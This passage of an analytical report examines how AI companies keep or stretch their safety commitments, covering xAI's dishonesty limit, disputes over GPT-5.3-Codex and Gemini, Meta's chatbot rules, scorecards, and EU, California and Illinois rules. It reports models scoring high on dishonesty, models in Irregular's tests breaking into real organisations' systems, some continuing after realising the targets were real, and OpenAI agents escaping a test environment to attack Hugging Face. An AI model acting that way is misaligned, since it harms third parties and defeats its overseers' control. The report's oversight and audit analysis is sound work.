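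Six days later, xAI published results for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. But in the same document, xAI said it had run these tests because people could use the model for general chat.

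The published limit has no exception for coding. Elsewhere, the framework says a release's benefits may outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark, but xAI's example is a release to trusted parties who would use a model's hacking abilities mainly for defence. The model card mentions neither this passage nor the limit.

xAI may still have been right about the risk. It ran MASK without the software that normally surrounds a coding agent, so the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves while writing code. The model was also weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability xAI measured. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent. A coding agent that falsely reports that a program passed its tests could certainly do harm. Whoever is right,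 xAI could have changed the limit before the launch and explained why, as the Seoul commitments allow.

The model was probably almost finished when xAI published the limit. Either the people who wrote the framework did not know the model's score, or they knew it and published a rule that the next release would break. The date of the first MASK result would show which is more likely.

In December 2025, xAI kept the limit, still without an exception for coding. Some later models came close to it. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, so the model passes only when it reasons first. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Scores just under the limit may mean that xAI improved its models to meet it, or that it relied on the setting that passed. xAI's June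 2026 framework gives no MASK figure in its sections on loss of control and on accepting risk (xAI, 2026). The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which outsiders will find much harder to check than a numerical limit.

Gallagher, whose group tracks companies' safety promises, describes two other disputes over scope. One concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and which was its first model classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. She argues that this classification should have triggered extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure this ability. If the ability isn't measured,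 the safeguards may never apply.

The other dispute concerns Google, which promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increases performance. That same month, an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told Gallagher's group that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The scores are weak evidence for this, because Deep Think gives a model more time to reason and should beat standard Gemini 3 Pro even on the older model. A log showing which model answered users on each day would resolve the question, as it would for the Bing test in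 India.

All three companies interpreted their rules in a way that allowed them to launch. Under the earlier test for honest confusion, this pattern is a warning sign, although overly strict interpretations are less likely to become public.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Meta staff may have broken a public promise by following a company document. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules on what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the document.

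Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the updated document. The Decoder (2025) later reported that Meta had changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

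An auditor who compared a contractor's decisions with the internal rules might have found perfect compliance. To find the problem, she would have had to compare the rules with Meta's public policy. Approvers of a document that long may read the general principles carefully and skim the examples. But a contractor who judges hundreds of answers a day will probably look for the nearest example, so the examples need the closest reading.

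Reuters's report is strong evidence of what the rules allowed and who had approved them, but much weaker evidence of how often any team applied the worst passages. Stone's explanation that those passages were an error could be true even though several departments approved them, but the departments' approval would then have been of little use as a check.

### Test settings that nobody checked

Irregular is an outside firm that tests models for AI companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a startup with offices in Israel and the United States. The firm builds simulated computer networks and tests whether models can break into them. During tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations.

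Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environment did. In one scenario, Irregular's engineers had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to "human oversight" and says the firm normally checks for such overlaps. Some of the models stopped when they realised that a target was real, while others continued.

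Irregular built the environment and Anthropic told the models what it contained, so either could have discovered that the instructions did not match the settings. Anthropic acknowledged that both organisations could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. When two organisations share a check, each may rely on the other to do it. For example, a firm that is solely responsible for checking internet access and does so 90% of the time would miss 10% of faults. Two firms that share the job and each independently check only 30% of the time would together miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7). A contract should therefore name one organisation, and preferably one person, to check each setting.

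Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular wrote that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to question a setup that seems to be working.

The companies learned of the problem in different ways:

| Company | How it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its own test records on 23 and 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
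| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | By 7 August |
| Meta | Unclear | By 7 August |
| Google | Accounts differ | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Anthropic's earlier security drive had left out tests run by third parties. The company began its search only after OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an OpenAI test environment. By then, about three months had passed since the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

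The accounts of Google's case differ on how Google learned of the incidents, which matters to an auditor. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected them in July. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Irregular informed Google at the end of that month. Google's monitoring worked, though two months late, if it found the incidents first, but it may have missed all three if Irregular had to tell Google about them.

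Google also decided not to publish what had happened until The Wall Street Journal reported it. According to Qazinform, Google's reason was that the model had stopped by itself and had not acted against its intended goals. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google made sure the three companies knew and that it saw no damage to them. But the fact that the model stopped doesn't excuse the faulty settings, which other customers of the same testing firm had reason to want to know about.

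Reading test records at random would probably not have revealed the fault. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one of them. Irregular also pointed out that monitoring software struggles with these records, because a hacking test is full of behaviour that looks like an attack. Checking the machines' internet connection before the first run would have taken far less work and been more likely to reveal the fault.

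Live monitoring can also limit the damage when a check fails. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Irregular disabled the affected test and promised clearer documentation of each test's setup, more human review of what models do, and repeated checks of fictional names. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the firm had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Anthropic promised to monitor tests more closely as they run and to check its vendors more rigorously, and it was discussing an independent review with METR.

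Outsiders still have little evidence that these changes are working. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised Irregular for giving no dates, no named owners for its corrections and no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular also traced the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic described three incidents, each in a different scenario. The real domain name can explain only one of them, while the open internet connection contributed to all three. Better domain names alone would therefore not have prevented the other two.

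Irregular may not be the right source for a full count. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. Irregular wrote in its August account that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's comment came about a month later. A testing firm has reason to protect its customers' confidence as well as its own reputation. An auditor should get the list of tests from the firm's invoices and ask each customer separately.

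### Matching the remedy to the failure

The kind of failure determines which evidence an auditor needs and who has to correct it:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Evidence to ask for | Who has to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or late step | GPT-4 features, if OpenAI released them unapproved; Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | Dated approvals, test results and releases | The product group |
| Step without authority | GPT-4o update | Testers' objections and the reasons for overruling them | Whoever approves launches |
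| Disputed scope | Grok Code Fast 1; GPT-5.3-Codex; Deep Think update | A ruling on the rule's meaning, dated before the launch | The authors of the rule |
| Conflicting internal rule | Meta's chatbot standards | The staff rulebook and the public policy, side by side | The people who approved the rulebook |
| Duty lost between organisations | Tests at Irregular | The contract, and the name of whoever checks each setting | The developer and the contractor together |

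Some cases could go in more than one row. If Google's promise did not cover experimental releases, the Gemini 2.5 Pro card belongs under disputed scope. The GPT-4o update involved both a missing test and testers without enough authority. A test for sycophancy might have made the testers' objection much harder to overrule.

An auditor who puts a case in the wrong row may recommend a useless or harmful fix. Giving Irregular's customers more reviewers would have done little good if each reviewer still assumed someone else had checked the internet connection. At Meta, training contractors to follow the written standards more closely could have produced more of the conversations the company said it prohibited.

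## Can public scorecards, laws and audits see inside a company?

Leaks and lawsuits exposed several of the failures at product groups and contractors, but outsiders can't count on either. They usually have to rely on what companies publish, which several research groups have used to score the companies. Governments have also begun to require more disclosure, and Illinois will require independent audits. Nearly all of this information describes a company as a whole rather than its individual offices or teams.

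### Scores based on disclosures

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count.

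OpenAI did best, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst, with 13%, or four points. The average was 53%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That commitment has three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who can reach the weights.

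A company that scores zero may still be guarding its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep its commitments without publishing evidence, and that it may have good reason to be quiet about security. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. A point is also weak evidence of what happens in a particular office, because a company can publish a good description of its insider-threat programme whether or not its Dublin office follows it.

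One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company could earn that point with no safety staff in São Paulo. Better information would not help much if the result were still a single score. Suppose the researchers knew everything about a company's 20 offices and weighted them equally. If one office failed one of 30 equally weighted indicators, the company's score would fall by 100 / (30 × 20), or about 0.17 percentage points.

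### Scores for written frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scores the promises in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), its researchers assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

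The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best promise anyone has made on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10% and 50%, the ceiling is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%, though neither company averages above 37.5%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score. It is a useful response to companies that call stronger promises impractical, because a competitor has already made each of them, but it doesn't prove that one company could keep them all at once.

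The gap between ceiling and median was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions and who checks them, so they are the closest the study comes to assessing individual units. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

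A company would get the same score whether its offices followed its safety framework or ignored it. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. They conclude that current frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account, partly because wording such as "may consider" leaves outsiders unable to tell what would count as a breach.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a wider range of evidence for its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. They relied mainly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The reviewers thought these three companies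 and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Of the four that didn't respond, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Not responding may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may be less likely to reply. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to deploy a model and can add their own safety controls. Mistral has a point about the customers' role, because when a customer runs a model on its own servers, an index of the developer's policies provides little evidence of whether anyone installed the controls.

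A survey could at least ask for review coverage in each office. But head office would probably fill it in, so a reviewer would still need a way to check the answers.

### Is disclosure the only fair basis for comparison?

Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons are fairer when they use only companies' own disclosures, because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. Public documents are also the only evidence available for every company. If a scorecard used leaks, companies such as Microsoft would lose points partly because their employees talk to journalists.

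This is a good argument for using disclosures to compare how open companies are, but a much weaker one for using them to judge whether people follow the rules, because every company can hide a bad office in the same way. If two firms publish identical policies, they will get the same score even if one firm's Brazilian office reviews 75% of its releases and the other's reviews all of them.

Evidence can be comparable without covering whole companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it. If every company reported how many releases required review at each office and how many were reviewed in time, researchers could compare something closer to what companies actually do. They would still need a way to verify the figures, which is one reason for laws and audits.

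### Duties under the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with how a company organises its staff. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks (severe risks that could spread widely), give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

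These responsibilities run from the board down to operational teams. They include overseeing the company's work on risk, managing particular risks, monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is effective. The resources include staff, money, information and computing power. If a safety team could show that leaders had routinely refused its requests for computing power, as reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, a regulator could ask whether the company had met this duty.

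In the code's examples of a healthy culture, staff can challenge decisions about risk, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the company acts on internal reports. Anonymous surveys can show whether employees understand the framework and feel comfortable raising concerns. The Baker Panel measured similar things at BP's refineries, but a signatory to the code doesn't have to publish survey results for each site, so it could satisfy much of the commitment with a good company-wide average.

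Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies have an incentive to sign because they can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, but the code provides for publishing only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. An outsider therefore can't use Commitment 8 to find out who is responsible for reviews in a Dublin office, although the AI Office could ask.

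The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and no penalty over staffing or risk culture appears to be public. A requirement for "appropriate" resources will also be hard to enforce until someone decides how much is enough.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. They may not mislead the public about whether they do. Each framework must cover how internal governance will ensure that people carry it out. A company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

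Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute in certain ways to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Those ways include helping someone make a biological weapon and evading its developer's control. A Brazilian office that launches a voice feature without testing it for ordinary fraud would probably not break this law, even if it broke a company rule.

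Employees may be the best source of information about a particular unit. SB 53 requires large developers to provide a way to report concerns anonymously, and it specifically protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would normally include a safety tester but might not include a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model. Other whistleblower laws could still protect the salesperson.

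The public will not learn much about individual units from these reports. The law firm ZwillGen says that, starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish one on incidents. Both will be anonymised and aggregated. This protects people who might otherwise be easy to identify, especially in a small office, but readers may not be able to tell whether ten complaints are about one office or ten.

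The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, a rate that brings in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the earlier calculation of whether a unit gains by skipping a check, a fine of this size would rarely change the result for a major launch. Several violations would cost more, though, and a public finding could also damage a company's reputation.

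The California Legislature did not expect *California SB 53* (2025) to be enough on its own. It declared in the act that it wanted more transparency, but that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex breach the law?

The first public allegation of a breach came about a month after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, Gallagher's group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards, which concern deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The group argued that OpenAI broke the law by breaking its own framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks.

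OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, since it read the rule as covering only models that could also work independently for long periods. A company spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown this ability in indirect tests. Internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had agreed.

The Midas Project doubted that indirect tests could settle the matter, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

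The Midas Project's best argument is about timing, because it doesn't depend on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI published its interpretation with the release, when it had an obvious interest in a narrow reading. Still, it is hard to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule, and Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 remains legally uncertain.

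The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling or fine appears to have followed, so the allegation remains unresolved. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the model's rating and its reasons for omitting the safeguards. If a field team had switched off a safeguard for one large customer, the group would have had no public document to read. The episode shows that outsiders can check some central decisions about major models, but it gives little reason to think they could catch a regional office or field team breaking a commitment.

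### What a subpoena can produce

California has since taken OpenAI to court over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI model host. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to define narrowly which incidents developers would have to monitor.

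The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued. Its two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on SB 53 itself.

California's suit against OpenAI concerns the company's research and testing, not a regional office, but it makes the sort of accusation that a scorecard could not support. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more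 than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The California Attorney General's Office says it learned little from OpenAI, even with subpoenas. It says the company answered with blog posts, "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and had engaged constructively with the office. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

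No court has ruled on any of this, and a prosecutor's complaint gives only one side. But if the state's description of the documents is right, an official with the power to demand records may still not receive useful ones. Australia's eSafety got X's staff numbers for a single country by asking for them in a compulsory notice. It is easy to tell when a company hasn't answered a narrow question about one office.

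### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers won't have to pay an independent third party for yearly compliance audits until January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with other laws, which rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves.

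Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that the laws in California, New York and Illinois together cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because the developers' models are available to people in those states. An audit under the Illinois law could therefore include work by staff in London or Bangalore, if the framework applies to it, though an auditor would not necessarily choose to visit those offices.

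What the public learns will depend on the published results. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law sets rules for auditors' access to the company and for reporting, keeping and publishing their findings. It also requires frameworks to cover internal governance and the risks from a company's own use of its models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, employees will get confidential ways to report concerns and protection from retaliation. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law, but no audit is required yet.

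A yearly audit may also find breaches late. If breaches happen evenly through the year and the auditor examines the records at the end, the average breach is six months old by then. A product group could have released several new versions in that time. The audit can still lead the group to change its procedure, but it comes too late to protect people who used the first version.

A more serious problem, according to Gallagher, is that auditors can only check a company against the rules it has. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. She describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. If so, even a thorough, independent audit could leave many of the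 company's public commitments unchecked.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict rules had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Fining companies for breaking detailed promises would also give them a reason to make fewer of them.

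One way to reduce this problem is to have someone else write the standard. In American financial auditing, an independent board sets the accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for a government to decide what AI regulation should achieve and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. That objection is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities than for basic bookkeeping. A standard-setter could require every company to define "release" the same way and record whether a review preceded it, without having to predict what next year's models will do.

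### Compliance reviewers and embedded evaluators

Companies can admit outsiders before 2028. In a compliance review, an independent person checks whether staff followed the company's own framework. Anthropic promised to arrange a similar review about once a year in an earlier version of its policy. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company more continuously and could learn about a decision in time to question it, rather than reconstructing it from files months later.

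In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies as part of a wider proposal for a coordinated slowdown. He committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the wider proposal and said that labs whose experiments are unsafe should be shut down.

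It is unclear how far either company has got in appointing evaluators, but pressure for outside oversight has continued to grow. The same Tom's Hardware article reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, among other demands. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. At the end of September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that promises "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as voluntary.

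Whoever does the reviewing would need access to the units, not just to the central safety team:

| Access | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|
| Billing records and server logs by country | Launches or model changes that an office left off its own list |
| Dated approvals and test results, with earlier drafts | Whether the review came before the launch, and whether its findings changed under pressure |
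| Private interviews with staff and contractors whom the reviewer picks | Whether people know the rule, and whether a manager has told them to ignore it |
| The product with its local settings and filters | Whether the safeguards work for that office's customers |
| Contracts with customers, resellers and testing firms | What each customer may do, and who has to carry out each check |
| Rules for pay and bonuses | Whether staff lose money by waiting for a review |

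Most of the items in the table don't require access to model weights, so a reviewer could check many commitments without creating a new way to steal a model. A company could still reasonably worry about giving an outsider so much access, because customers' secrets are harder to protect. A reviewer can often start with billing and usage figures, as Microsoft's second investigation in Israel did, and ask to see more only where these don't fit the contract.

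How much an audit can cover also depends on the number of evaluators. If a proper check of one release takes 40 hours, ten evaluators who each work 1,600 hours a year can check 400 releases. That is about 16% of the reviews Microsoft counted in a year, so a team this size would have to check a sample of releases from each office.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the people they are checking. If a product group has a say in whether the company renews a third-party evaluator's one-year contract, she could be as vulnerable to pressure as Boeing's unit members were when she criticises that group. A longer contract with a fixed fee would help, as would the right to report directly to the board and to publish disagreements.

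Anthropic and OpenAI could make their promise easier to check by publishing who employs the evaluators, when they started, what records they can open and which units they have visited. Evaluators who visit only research teams in San Francisco may learn a lot about how the companies train their models, but they will know only what head office tells them about a launch in São Paulo.
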